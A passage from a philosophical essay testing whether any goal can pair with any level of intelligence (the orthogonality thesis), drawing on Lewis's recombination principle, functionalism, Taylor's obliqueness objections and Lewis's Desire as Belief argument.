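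Overlap also doesn't explain why some properties exclude each other. Lewis asks why something that has a mass of five kilograms, because it consists of five one-kilogram parts, could not *also* have a mass of one kilogram. His point is that Armstrong has not explained why it couldn't, not that it could. Someone who thinks that genius excludes an interest in sand would likewise have to give a reason beyond the fact that the two share some ingredients.

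Armstrong's principle can be disputed even for simple universals. According to the same encyclopedia article, he acknowledged that their independence is "ultimately an empirical matter", but he thought that assuming it was justified, unless the evidence goes against it, because it simplifies the theory of possibility.

Applying the principle to properties is also controversial among Lewis's followers. In the 2009 paper, Lewis argues that two fundamental properties could change places throughout the world. Curtis illustrates this with a world of four objects, two with property P above two with property N. If P and N change places, we get a second world that looks the same and has laws of the same form, but the objects with N are now above those with P. Lewis counted this as a different possibility, a view called *quidditism*. Curtis remarks that this view fits badly with Lewis's official account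 of properties, on which a property is the set of all its instances in all worlds. Such a set is not part of any world, so it is hard to see how we could take it out of one and put it back elsewhere. Curtis tries to restate the argument in terms Lewis could accept, but Lenart (2020), in *On the Lewisian Principle of Recombination and Quidditism*, argues that the attempt fails and that a follower of Lewis must give up either quidditism or some other part of his metaphysics.

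The argument about goals does not need quidditism, but the example shows why goals and capacities are poor candidates for swapping roles. P and N can change places only if each remains the same property after taking over the other's entire role. Intelligence could not remain the same property in such a swap, because a property that played the role of electric charge and had nothing to do with prediction or planning would not be intelligence.

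### Recombining particles

Lewis says in the review that what we get from recombination depends on what the elements of the world are. If they are point particles, we can rearrange them to put the head and neck of an emu on the body of a kangaroo, but we cannot combine the mass of an electron with the charge of a quark. If instead each particle is a "layer-cake", as Armstrong thinks, with one layer for its mass and another for its charge, we can recombine the layers to get new kinds of particle. Bricker distinguishes the plenitude of "world-contents" from the plenitude of recombinations, so he would treat the question of what kinds of thing there could be in a separate part of the theory of possibility.

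The argument for free pairing treats an agent's goal and capacity as separate parts, like two layers of a cake. The difficulties with components and properties suggest that agents are more like the emu, which is an arrangement of particles. But recombining particles only gives us arrangements, and doesn't settle which of those are agents with a given goal and a given capacity.

A small example shows that this gap is real. In a row of four tiles, each tile can be black or white regardless of the others, so all sixteen patterns are possible. Some patterns are symmetrical, meaning they read the same from either end, and some have an odd number of black tiles, but no pattern has both features. In a symmetrical row, the first tile matches the last and the second matches the third, so the number of black tiles is always even.

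The necessary connection here is between two features of the whole row, both of which depend on all four tiles, and not between distinct tiles. The other three combinations all occur. Four patterns are symmetrical with an even number of black tiles, four are asymmetrical with an even number, and eight are asymmetrical with an odd number. Someone who knew only that the tiles vary freely, and that symmetry and oddness each occur, would be wrong to infer that the two could occur together.

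Intelligence and a love of sand could be incompatible in the same way as symmetry and oddness in the row of tiles. Even if every particle is independent of every other, as Hume's dictum requires, there might be no arrangement of particles that has both. As with the tiles, this would not be the kind of mysterious necessary connection that Humeans reject.

The example also gives the defender some support. With five tiles, a row can be symmetrical and have an odd number of black tiles if only the middle tile is black. Similarly, even if a goal and a level of capacity could not go together in agents of one design, they might in a larger or different one. An opponent of free pairing therefore has to rule out every design, since a single suitable one is enough to make the pairing possible.

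We can settle the matter for tiles because we can define symmetry and oddness in terms of tiles, but we have no comparable definitions of a goal or a level of capacity in terms of particles. Someone could still describe an arrangement of particles, such as a machine running a certain program, and argue that it would be a brilliant sand-counter. It would then follow from the recombination of particles that the arrangement is possible. And if Lewis is right that the arrangement of fundamental qualities fixes everything else about a world, nothing more is needed to make it an agent. But this approach requires a separate argument for each design, which the argument from recombination was supposed to avoid.

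### Things in the same place and large-scale things

Jessica Wilson has objected that Lewis's principle provides too few possibilities because it fails to account for distinct fundamental entities that overlap in space and for certain large-scale entities. The principle guarantees that things can coexist if they are in different positions, so it does not clearly imply that two fundamental fields, for example, could fill the same region. A principle about small things and their positions also might not give us everything that could exist on a larger scale.

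Both objections matter for the argument about goals, because a goal and a capacity may be spread over the same brain, and an intelligent agent is a large-scale thing. If the principle cannot establish even that two fundamental entities could share a place, we can hardly rely on it for two features of a mind.

In *Lewis, Wilson, Hume*, Gibilisco (2016) defends Lewis, arguing that Wilson's objections overlook features of his metaphysics that can solve both problems. A follower of Lewis can answer Wilson in at least two natural ways. One is to say that large-scale things consist of small ones, so once we have every arrangement of the small things, we have the large ones too. Another is to apply the principle to fundamental properties as well as to spatial parts, as Lewis (2009) does, so that two such properties could occur in the same place.

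These answers may be enough to defend Lewis's account of what is possible, but they do not help the argument for free pairing. Even if recombination allows every arrangement of particles, it is unclear whether any of them combines great intelligence with a given goal. And even if fundamental properties can share a place, goals and levels of intelligence do not seem to be fundamental.

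## Whether goals and capacities are defined through each other

If goals and levels of intelligence are not fundamental, we need an account of what they are before we can tell whether they are distinct. On Lewis's account, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Philosophers usually call this view functionalism, though Lewis (1994) says in *Reduction of Mind* that he doesn't know whether he is a functionalist, because people disagree about what the word means.

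### Roles and realisers

Lewis's simplest example, in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), is a combination lock on a bicycle chain. We know what it is for the lock to be unlocked if we know that setting the combination typically unlocks it, and that an unlocked lock typically opens with a gentle pull. This pattern of causes and effects is the *role*. Setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs inside the lock. This alignment plays the role, so it is the *realiser*. Lewis concludes that in these locks, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. He thinks patterns of brain activity realise our mental states in the same way, though the realisers might be quite different in some other creature.

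Mental states are harder to define than the states of a lock because their causes and effects include other mental states. Ann's desire to stay dry will lead her to open her umbrella only if she also believes it is raining, and that belief will lead her to open it only if she also wants to stay dry. It seems circular to define each state by its effects in combination with the other.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains how to define terms through each other without circularity. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, but they can work out what the names mean from the story. X is the first of the three people who fit the whole story. If only Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit it,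 in that order, then X is Plum.

We can treat Ann's belief and desire in the same way. Let T(x, y) mean that rain typically causes x, and that x and y together typically cause Ann to open her umbrella. Then

(belief, desire) = the only pair (x, y) such that T(x, y).

The right-hand side contains no mental words, so the definition is not circular. A realistic definition would need many more clauses to single out one pair. Lewis proposes to use all our common knowledge about how mental states affect one another and our actions.

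He calls this kind of joint definition a "package deal". We cannot define desire without saying that there is another kind of state it works with, so belief and desire cannot be defined independently. But this does not mean that particular beliefs and desires must occur together. Ann can want to stay dry on a sunny day, when she doesn't believe that it is raining. The definition requires only that some state plays the other role, not that she is in that state now.

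The definition doesn't tie particular desires to particular amounts of skill either. Lewis suggests that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions as temperature relates objects to numbers. If we treat desire the same way, the commonplaces about it will be general. For example, for any p, someone who wants p and believes that an action would bring p about tends to take that action. We can replace p with "sand gets counted" as easily as with "I survive". Bostrom's notion of means-ends reasoning is just as general, since explaining it requires mentioning ends but not any particular end.

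We define goals and reasoning capacities partly through each other, which is a reason to doubt that they are wholly distinct. But the dependence seems to be generic. A goal requires some capacity and means-ends reasoning requires some goal, with no particular one specified in either case, so any goal might still be combined with any capacity.

### Moving a realiser into another mind

Lewis says in the 1966 paper that a state has its causal role only "accidentally, in virtue of causal laws". The realiser can therefore exist without playing the role. For example, if we take the discs out of a lock and lay them on a workbench in the same arrangement, the slots still line up, but this unlocks nothing.

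Suppose a brain state, N, realises a dim creature's desire that sand be counted. Recombination may allow a world in which a brilliant brain contains a duplicate of N, but whether that brain wants sand counted depends on what N does in it. This explains why swapping the stores of a theorem-proving machine and a sand-counting machine need not swap their goals.

Lewis applied recombination to mental states, but for a different purpose. If one kind of state realises pain in one possible creature and another kind realises it in another, then by recombination the two creatures could live in the same world. This puts two creatures side by side, like a dragon and a unicorn, without putting one creature's desire into the other's head.

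A defender of the argument might reply that N is only part of the realiser, which may also include the connections through which N guides the creature's planning. Lewis gives this idea some support with an example of two calculators of the same design. Each stores a carried digit in a register, but a switch selects a different register in each. Lewis says that the same state plays this role in both, namely the state of whichever register the switch selects. To identify this state, we have to look at the switch as well as the register.

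However, if we include N's connections to the planner, the realiser probably contains part of the planner and so overlaps with the creature's reasoning capacity. If we leave the connections out, N may be wholly distinct from the planner, but a duplicate of N need not be a desire for counted sand. The argument from recombination needs something that is separate from the capacity and enough by itself to give an agent the goal. If functionalism is true, we have little reason to expect such a thing to exist.

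Even a duplicate of the whole creature might have a different goal. The laws of nature determine what a state causes, and many Humeans think that these laws are just regularities in what happens throughout a world. A recombined world could therefore contain a duplicate of the creature but have laws under which it wanted something else, or nothing at all. The defender needs a world with suitable laws as well as suitable duplicates. There may well be such a world, but containing the duplicates does not guarantee that a world has suitable laws.

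### Madmen and defective calculators

Simple functionalism implies that nobody could be in pain unless the pain had roughly the usual causes and effects in that person. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis allowed for exceptions. As *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) explains, he held that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the "appropriate population". This might be our own population, since "pain" is our word. It might also be one the individual belongs to, preferably a natural kind, such as a species, in which the individual is not exceptional. A madman could then be in pain even if his pain had strange causes and made him do strange things.

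*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) extends this view to beliefs and desires. Lewis compares the madman to a defective pocket calculator. In calculators of a certain model, a particular hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a faulty calculator of that model, the same hardware state may have different effects, but we would still say that the number is in its register because of how the model normally works.

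This seems to offer an easy way to get a genius who wants sand counted. We take a species in which N normally realises that desire, and put N into a brilliant but abnormal member of that species. On Lewis's view, she may have the desire even if N has no effect on what she does.

But this is hardly what Bostrom had in mind. He says that motivations may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", and the abnormal genius's desire for counted sand plays no part in her decisions. A functionalist can explain why this condition is reasonable, since guiding decisions is a large part of what goals do. Lewis's exceptions make little difference here, since he insists that they cannot be common.

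*Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's recipe, which relies on what is normal in a population, leads to "maximal indeterminacy", meaning that we could interpret anyone as having any internally consistent system of beliefs and desires. The paper does not treat this as a reason to reject Lewis's kind of functionalism. But if the argument is right, free pairing would be true far too easily, because we could interpret any genius as loving sand, and equally well as hating it. For the orthogonality thesis, it is better to require that a goal plays its role in the agent who has it.

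### Necessary connections that come from definitions

If we define desires by their effects, desires seem necessarily connected to what people do. So it may seem that a functionalist must either give up Hume's dictum or deny that desires are distinct from actions.

Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, discusses an argument of this kind. Isolde wants to see Tristan alone and believes that the best way to do so is to sneak out of her room. If she seemed to have that belief and to want this more than any competing option, but did not even intend to sneak out, we would conclude that we had been wrong about her wants or her beliefs. So her wants and beliefs are conceptually connected to her intention. Some philosophers think that causes are never conceptually connected to their effects, and so conclude that wants and beliefs do not cause actions.

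Sayre-McCord replies with the example of a magnet. If iron filings do not move towards a rock, and nothing is interfering, then the rock is not a magnet. This is a conceptual connection, because attracting iron is part of what we mean by "magnet". Yet magnets cause filings to move. He concludes that the principle separating causes from their effects does not apply to things we pick out by their function.

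Lewis agrees that there is a conceptual connection but keeps Hume's dictum. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis writes that "the necessity is verbal". A state that is in fact a desire could have failed to play its role, but then it would not have deserved the name "desire". Likewise, a magnetic rock could have existed without attracting iron, but then we would not have called it a magnet.

Sayre-McCord considers a similar move by Donald Davidson, who distinguished connections between descriptions from connections between the things described. He worries that if a mental description has nothing to do with why a state has its effects, then having a reason does not explain what somebody does. This is a serious problem for a theory of action, but it gives us no reason to deny that the rock and the filings are distinct. Lewis's account makes it clearer that we can recombine rocks and brain states, but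 can't assume that a rock will still be a magnet, or a brain state still a desire, wherever we put it.

Sayre-McCord also holds that wanting, believing and a weak kind of rationality "stand or fall together". This rationality requires only that wants and beliefs combine intelligibly to produce action, so it is compatible with absurd beliefs and self-destructive desires. It sets a low minimum of reasoning for having any goal, and nothing in it suggests that better reasoners have fewer goals open to them.

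He adds that our functional definitions of wants and beliefs may be only "nominal", meaning that they help us pick something out before we know what it really is. People could recognise water before they knew it was H₂O, and psychologists might similarly discover that wants and beliefs are more closely connected, or less, than our ordinary definitions imply. Such definitions cannot settle whether goals and capacities are distinct, because that depends on what goals and capacities really are.

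### An agent that values paperclips and one that values stamps

A goal can depend on some capacity and still vary while the capacity stays the same. Suppose, for example, that an agent must choose between two acts with the following chances of producing a paperclip, a stamp or nothing.

| | Paperclip | Stamp | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Act 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The agent chooses the act with the higher expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An agent that values only paperclips gives a paperclip the value 1 and everything else the value 0. Its expected utilities are

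- act 1: (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.7
- act 2: (0.1 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.1

so it chooses act 1. An agent that values only stamps gets 0.2 for act 1 and 0.8 for act 2, so it chooses act 2. The two agents make exactly the same predictions and compare the acts by the same method. They differ only in the values they give to the outcomes.

Now suppose we remove the distinction between paperclips and stamps from the agent's model of the world, so that it can represent only "an object" and "nothing". Each act has a 0.9 chance of producing an object (0.7 + 0.2 for one, 0.1 + 0.8 for the other). The agent can still want an object, but that goal gives it no reason to prefer either act. It can no longer have the goal of getting paperclips or of getting stamps, because its model doesn't distinguish between them.

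Always choosing act 1 is not enough to give a machine the goal of getting paperclips without this distinction. Suppose the acts exchange their probabilities. An agent that wants paperclips and learns of the change will switch to act 2. The machine cannot represent the change, so it will go on choosing act 1, which now produces a stamp 80 per cent of the time. This shows that it was not choosing act 1 *because* that act was likely to produce a paperclip.

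So to have the goal of getting paperclips, an agent must at least be able to distinguish paperclips from other things, predict which acts will produce them, and choose on the basis of those predictions. As with the stored ranking of ten outcomes, extra memory would not make up for lacking these abilities.

This minimum also means that the goal and the capacity overlap, because the agent uses the same distinction between paperclips and stamps for both. Lewis's principle applies only to wholly distinct things, so we can't apply it to the goal and the capacity here. But we don't need the principle to see that either goal can go with these predictions, because we have described an agent of each kind.

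Once an agent is intelligent enough to have a goal, becoming more intelligent need not change that goal. Suppose the agent learns to distinguish steel paperclips from brass ones, and finds that act 1 has a 0.4 chance of producing a steel one and a 0.3 chance of producing a brass one. If it gives both kinds the value 1, the expected utility of act 1 is still 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. In any more detailed model where each new outcome falls under exactly one old outcome, we can likewise give the new outcome the value of the old one. A better planner could also compare thousands of acts instead of two and still choose by the number of paperclips it expected.

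The example leaves open whether agents could become much more intelligent just by adding detail in this way, or whether they would have to replace some of their old categories. It also assumes that the agent wants only what its list of values covers. If building a sufficiently good model of the world required other final desires, such as curiosity, then a brilliant agent that valued only paperclips would be impossible, even though we could write down its values.

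### Goals that depend on the agent's surroundings

Even a perfect duplicate of the paperclip-loving agent might not want paperclips. According to *content externalism*, what an agent's beliefs and desires are about depends partly on the agent's surroundings. Lewis discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, even with everything in his head the same. Likewise, if Pierre wants to visit London, a duplicate of him in those circumstances would want to visit Bristol.

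Hilary Putnam's better-known example concerns Twin Earth, a planet where a liquid called XYZ looks and behaves like water. Oscar, on Earth, believes that water often falls from clouds. His counterpart on Twin Earth has never come across water, so his corresponding belief is supposedly about XYZ.

Lewis thinks it is absurd to hold, as some externalists might, that the content of every belief and desire depends on the surroundings. On that view, a brain in a bottle that exactly duplicates yours but has interacted only with a computer would share none of your beliefs, and a duplicate of you that formed by chance a moment ago would have no beliefs at all. Lewis thinks there must be some sense in which they believe what you do. He calls what they share with you *narrow* content, in contrast to *wide* content, which depends on what someone has come into contact with. He also doubts that all beliefs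 have wide content. For example, he doesn't think anyone could tell a convincing Twin Earth story about the belief that square pegs don't fit round holes.

If Lewis is right, a defender of free pairing can focus on narrow goals, such as wanting more of whatever one has heard of under the name "paperclip". But even these goals are not wholly intrinsic to the agent. Lewis claims only that duplicates have the same narrow content if they also live under the same laws and belong to the same kind.

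If the extreme externalist is right, the defender can duplicate the agent's surroundings too, as with the machine that wanted the sand on Boracay counted. She might need to include a paperclip factory and enough of its history for the new agent to have come into contact with paperclips. Being near a paperclip factory doesn't seem to limit how well an agent can reason, so externalism doesn't give us an example of a goal incompatible with high intelligence.

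### Taylor's objection to separate axes

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor doubts that we should think of goals and intelligence as separate axes. She distinguishes a weak claim, that arbitrarily intelligent agents can have any kind of goal, from a strong claim, that combining intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. She rejects the strong claim. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, though it does not lead all agents to the same values.

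One of her reasons is that human brains do not divide neatly into a part for beliefs and a part for values. What looks like a store of values may also contain information learned from experience, and people often change their values by talking and reflecting. If she is right, this is a good objection to premise (2) as applied to humans. It is not a good objection to free pairing, which could be true even of agents whose goals and capacities are thoroughly mixed.

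Taylor also argues that we can exchange beliefs for values without changing what an agent does. Suppose Alf thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, while Beth thinks heads is twice as likely as tails. Alf values a paperclip at 1 however the coin lands. Beth values it at 1 if the coin lands tails, but she cares only half as much about anything that happens if it lands heads. Each can choose between two tickets.

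- A ticket that pays a paperclip on heads is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to Alf and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to Beth.
- A ticket that pays a paperclip on tails is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to Alf and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to Beth.

If their other values follow the same pattern, any bet on the coin is worth two-thirds as much to Beth as to Alf, so they always rank these bets in the same order. From their choices alone, we can't tell which of them has which beliefs and values. Taylor thinks intelligence clearly affects what an agent believes. If beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, it would be surprising if intelligence did not affect values too.

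She regards this as one of her weaker arguments, and a functionalist has a fairly good answer to it. Lewis's definitions refer to how mental states affect one another, as well as to the choices they produce. Sayre-McCord similarly insists that we must explain an action by wants and beliefs that the agent actually has. In his example, someone on a rooftop uses magnets to move a hollow man made of tin foil. However complicated the man's movements are, he has no wants or beliefs, because nothing inside him represents the world. We might likewise be able to tell from what goes on inside Alf and Beth which of them thinks that the coin is biased. If nothing inside them showed this, it might be indeterminate what each of them wanted, but it would not follow that there is some particular goal that intelligent agents cannot have.

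Two of Taylor's other arguments bear more directly on the weak claim. The first is that inconsistent values limit an agent's intelligence. Suppose an agent prefers stamps to paperclips, buttons to stamps, and paperclips to buttons. Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange until it had its original paperclip back and less money. If these preferences amount to a final goal, a very intelligent agent may be unable to have that goal. But it is not clear that they do, because they don't give the agent any end to plan for. In any case, wanting only paperclips is not inconsistent.

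The second argument is that more intelligent agents tend to change their view of what exists, and there may be no good way to translate their old goals into the new terms. This makes it difficult to give each new outcome the value of an old one. Chemists once spoke of "dephlogisticated air", and Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether they were referring to oxygen or to nothing. If an agent's final goal were to collect dephlogisticated air, it would be hard to say what she would want after learning modern chemistry. Free pairing may therefore need an exception for goals that depend on mistakes about what exists.

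Paperclips, too, might seem a less natural category to a more intelligent agent, as Taylor suggests, but an agent can want something that does not belong to a natural category. Lewis points out that boiling is a physical process even though there is no exact point at which simmering becomes boiling. Someone who knows all about the physics can still want the water to boil. Likewise, a brilliant agent might find a few borderline cases of paperclips and go on making clear ones.

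The best reply to Taylor's remaining arguments is that they concern how intelligence and values tend to be related, while free pairing concerns which combinations are possible. For example, she discusses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, in which no part seems to stay fixed as a final goal would. This is one way of reasoning, so it doesn't show that every possible agent lacks a fixed final goal. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which goes further than Taylor in opposing orthogonality, accepts that we should expect strange minds. It objects to assuming that the systems people actually build will keep a stupid goal however much they reflect on it.

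This reply shows only that Taylor has not refuted free pairing. Taylor also discusses an argument in favor of it from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. So great intelligence can certainly be used to make paperclips, at least when the paperclips are a means to something else. Taylor replies that this argument exchanges values for beliefs, since it replaces an agent who wants paperclips for their own sake with one who has unusual beliefs about aliens. People might revise those beliefs as they became more intelligent.

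Her reply has some force, because the people in the example want wealth, not paperclips. But we can keep their predictions about how to make paperclips and attach the value directly to the paperclips, as in the choice between the two acts. The question is then whether an agent could be that intelligent and keep those values. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky describes how this might be impossible. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only if some defect stopped it from realising how pointless they were, and the same defect limited its intelligence. His claim would then be false, because an agent that made paperclips only for payment would not need the defect and could be more intelligent. This threatens free pairing only if recognising that a goal is pointless could, by itself, make an agent give it up.

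## Whether beliefs or rational agency bring goals with them

Recognising that a goal is pointless means forming a belief, and Humeans hold that no belief can change what an agent ultimately wants without help from some desire. Some of their opponents think that certain beliefs, especially about what is good or right, bring desires with them. Others think that certain goals come with being an agent, or at least with being a good one. If either view held in every possible world, a brilliant agent who cared only about sand might be impossible.

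### Smith on belief and desire as "distinct existences"

Michael Smith built *The Moral Problem* (1994) around three attractive claims that seem inconsistent. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) restates them roughly as follows.

1. Someone who judges that it is right to do something expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
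3. Motivation requires a suitable desire and a belief about means, and belief and desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

By (1), a moral judgement is a belief, and by (2), it brings motivation. But by (3), motivation also needs a desire, and if that desire is distinct from the belief, it is unclear why the two should go together.

Smith thinks rationality connects moral beliefs to desires, because moral beliefs are about what we would all want if we were fully rational. Suppose Ann believes that a fully rational person would want to keep a certain promise, but she does not want to keep it. She is violating a requirement of rationality, which she could satisfy either by acquiring the desire or by giving up the belief. But she can also go on violating it, so she can still have the belief without the desire.

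A defender of free pairing can copy this approach. She can then accept close connections between beliefs and desires without calling any combination of them impossible. However, the approach depends on (3), which anti-Humeans such as John McDowell reject.

### Besires

One way to reject (3) is to say that a moral judgement is a *besire*, a single mental state that is both a belief and a desire. Hume's dictum would then not apply, because the belief and the desire would not be distinct.

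In *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, Park (2013) distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the simple version, a besire that p is a belief that p together with a desire that p. Someone who judges that it is moral to save a drowning child would then want it to be *true* that saving the child is moral, which is an odd thing to want. On the sophisticated version, a besire that p is a belief that p together with a desire to act as if p were true. Someone with this besire would want to save the child, to praise anyone who does, and to condemn a strong swimmer who just watches.

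Smith's 1994 argument against besires relies on how beliefs and desires respond to evidence. Suppose you believe there is water in the refrigerator and want there to be. You open the door and see none. The belief tends to disappear, but the desire tends to remain, because you are still thirsty. A single state could not tend both to disappear and to remain.

Park points out that this argument works only against the simple version. Seeing the empty refrigerator ends both your belief that there is water in it and your desire to act as if there were, so the two sides of a sophisticated besire would disappear together.

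The test itself also has problems. Smith tries to explain what beliefs and desires are by how they respond to a contrary perception. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this explanation is circular if perceiving something includes believing it. If a perception is only an appearance, it may have no effect on a belief. For example, an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Some desires also fail the test. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting this as soon as it starts to lose. These cases make Smith's test a poor way to prove that beliefs and desires are distinct, though they don't show that beliefs are desires.

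Park gives a different argument, based on the bodily causes of beliefs and desires. You are thirsty, you believe there is water in the refrigerator, and you want to act on this belief by opening the door. Then you notice a bottle on the table and drink from it. You no longer want to open the refrigerator, but you still believe there is water inside. The strengths of the belief and the desire also vary separately. A desperately thirsty person with an eye disease may want very much to look in the refrigerator but be quite unsure what is in it.

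This shows that the belief about the refrigerator and the desire to open it are two states. But the theory Park is attacking concerns moral judgements, and the wish to save a child does not obviously come from a bodily condition like thirst. Park has to rely on people who are too listless to care, yet sincerely say they believe it is moral to save the child. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks such people have not fully grasped the moral belief. Park reasonably replies that they know their own minds better than Tenenbaum does, though people can be wrong about what they believe.

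Zangwill offers a case without listlessness. Two rational people are equally sure that taking a bribe is wrong, but one refuses a bribe and the other accepts it. Zangwill concludes that they differ in a desire that is separate from their moral judgement. Park thinks that a defender of besires can answer this by giving each besire two magnitudes, a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation. The two people would then have besires with the same confidence but different strengths.

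This answer saves besires by making them less of a threat to free pairing. If confidence and strength can vary separately, like the colour and shape of a marble globe, then being certain that bribery is wrong would guarantee some reluctance to take bribes, but perhaps only a very faint one.

### Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief

Lewis considered a more exact connection, on which a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He begins *Desire as belief* with an example he attributes to an anti-Humean. Your philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, and this belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "warm" and others "cold", and that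 you do want to hire the better philosopher, though you feel no enthusiasm for it.

In this case, then, both sides can agree that you have a desire to hire Meane. They disagree about whether your belief that it would be good guarantees that desire. Lewis states the anti-Humean view in terms of decision theory. Let C(A) be how confident a rational agent is that A is true, and let V(A) be how much she wants A to be true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each A there is a proposition Å (pronounced "A-halo"), which says that A is good. The thesis he calls Desire as Belief is that, for every A,

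V(A) = C(Å).

Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis saw no real difference between beliefs that necessarily come with desires and "besires", which are single states that function as both belief and desire. So he intended his argument to cover besires too.

Lewis gives the simplest form of the argument in his second paper on the subject, from 1996. He first derives a consequence of the thesis in three steps.

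- Learning that A is true does not change how much the agent wants A. Lewis takes V(A) to be an average of the values of the various ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Learning A leaves these weights as they were.
- The thesis has to hold after she learns A as well as before. Her confidence in Å is then what we write as C(Å given A).
- So C(Å given A) = V(A) = C(Å).

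Her confidence that A is good must therefore not depend on whether A is true. This can hold at one time and fail after she gets new evidence. Suppose A is the proposition that the department hires Meane, and she starts with a probability of 0.25 for each combination of A and Å. She then reads a letter suggesting that hiring Meane would be good but that the department won't do it, so she moves 0.15 from "neither" to "Å without A".

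| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A without Å | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Å without A | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C(Å) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C(Å given A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Her confidence that hiring Meane would be good rises to 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65. But C(Å given A) stays at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, because the letter affected only the cases where A is false. According to the thesis, she now wants A to degree 0.65 and would want it to degree 0.5 if she learned it was true. But by the first step, learning that A is true does not change how much she wants it.

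The same thing happens if she learns that at least one of A and Å is true. This rules out "neither" and leaves a probability of 1/3 for each of the other three combinations, so C(Å) is 2/3 while C(Å given A) is still 1/2. Lewis concludes that we must give up either Desire as Belief or the standard account of how to respond to evidence, and he gives up Desire as Belief.

### Ways to resist the argument

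Some critics reject the first step. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, which comes from Richard Jeffrey. On the usual reading of that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. If I have an even chance of winning £100, my expected winnings are £50, so the news that I have won is worth £50 to me. If my chance was already 90 per cent, the same news is worth only £10, and once I know that I have won, hearing it again is worth nothing. So V(A) changes when I learn A. This seems to me a good objection to Lewis's proof, but it doesn't save the simple thesis. The same paper refutes every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness, and that refutation doesn't rely on the first step.

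Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, find that three claims cannot all be true: that desire for A always matches belief in Å, the proposition that A is good; that learning A never changes how much one wants A; and that A and Å are sometimes correlated. A Humean will drop the first claim. But Bradley and List think that if A and Å are correlated, it is natural for someone who learns A to change how much she wants it, so an anti-Humean can reasonably drop the second claim.

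Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, denies that the letter could have the effect shown in the table. He argues that anyone who accepts the thesis must identify C(Å) with the probability that something good happens *if A is true*. The letter moved probability only among cases where A is false, so it could not have changed C(Å). Campbell admits that Lewis could fall back on his own earlier argument that no proposition's probability always matches a conditional probability in this way, but that argument is controversial too.

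Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but question one of its assumptions. Lewis assumes that, for each A, "A is good" expresses the same proposition, Å, for every agent and every state of mind. But if "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", it expresses different propositions when different people say it, and perhaps when one person says it before and after a change of mind. The probability of the old Å rises to 0.65 when the agent reads the letter, but "A is good" may no longer express that proposition.

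Lewis anticipated this and called it "too easy". If we can choose a new Å for every state of mind, we can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability, but it need not be the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that a solution can be easy and still succeed. They also point out that some serious ethical theories have the required form, such as the theory that the right act is the one the agent herself expects to do the most good.

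The loophole may help anti-Humeans, but it is compatible with free pairing, because its connection between belief and desire does not restrict what an agent can approve of. If an agent's belief that counting sand is good is a belief about her own approval, then someone who approves only of counting sand can believe that it is good and want it accordingly.

Another complaint is that Lewis misstates his opponent's view. He attributes to anti-Humeans a necessary connection that holds for everybody, but Desire as Belief is about *rational* agents. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes Smith's 1994 remark that Humeans need not deny that "the contingent coexistence of certain beliefs and desires is rationally required". A Humean could therefore accept Desire as Belief, and an anti-Humean could reject it in favour of some other connection. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991)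 recommends that both sides accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, a claim he argues is consistent with decision theory.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, prefers to treat Lewis's proof as an obstacle to stating anti-Humean views in decision theory, and one that both sides have reason to remove. Whether the proof succeeds makes little difference to free pairing. If it succeeds, it rules out one exact connection between belief and desire in ideally rational agents, but other connections might still restrict an agent's goals. If it fails, an irrational agent could still believe that something is good without wanting it.

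### Desire by Necessity

Lewis's second paper also discusses a view he calls Desire by Necessity, on which rational agents necessarily share a single ultimate desire. Let G be the proposition that something objectively good happens. The view is that, for every rational agent and every A,

V(A) = C(G given A).

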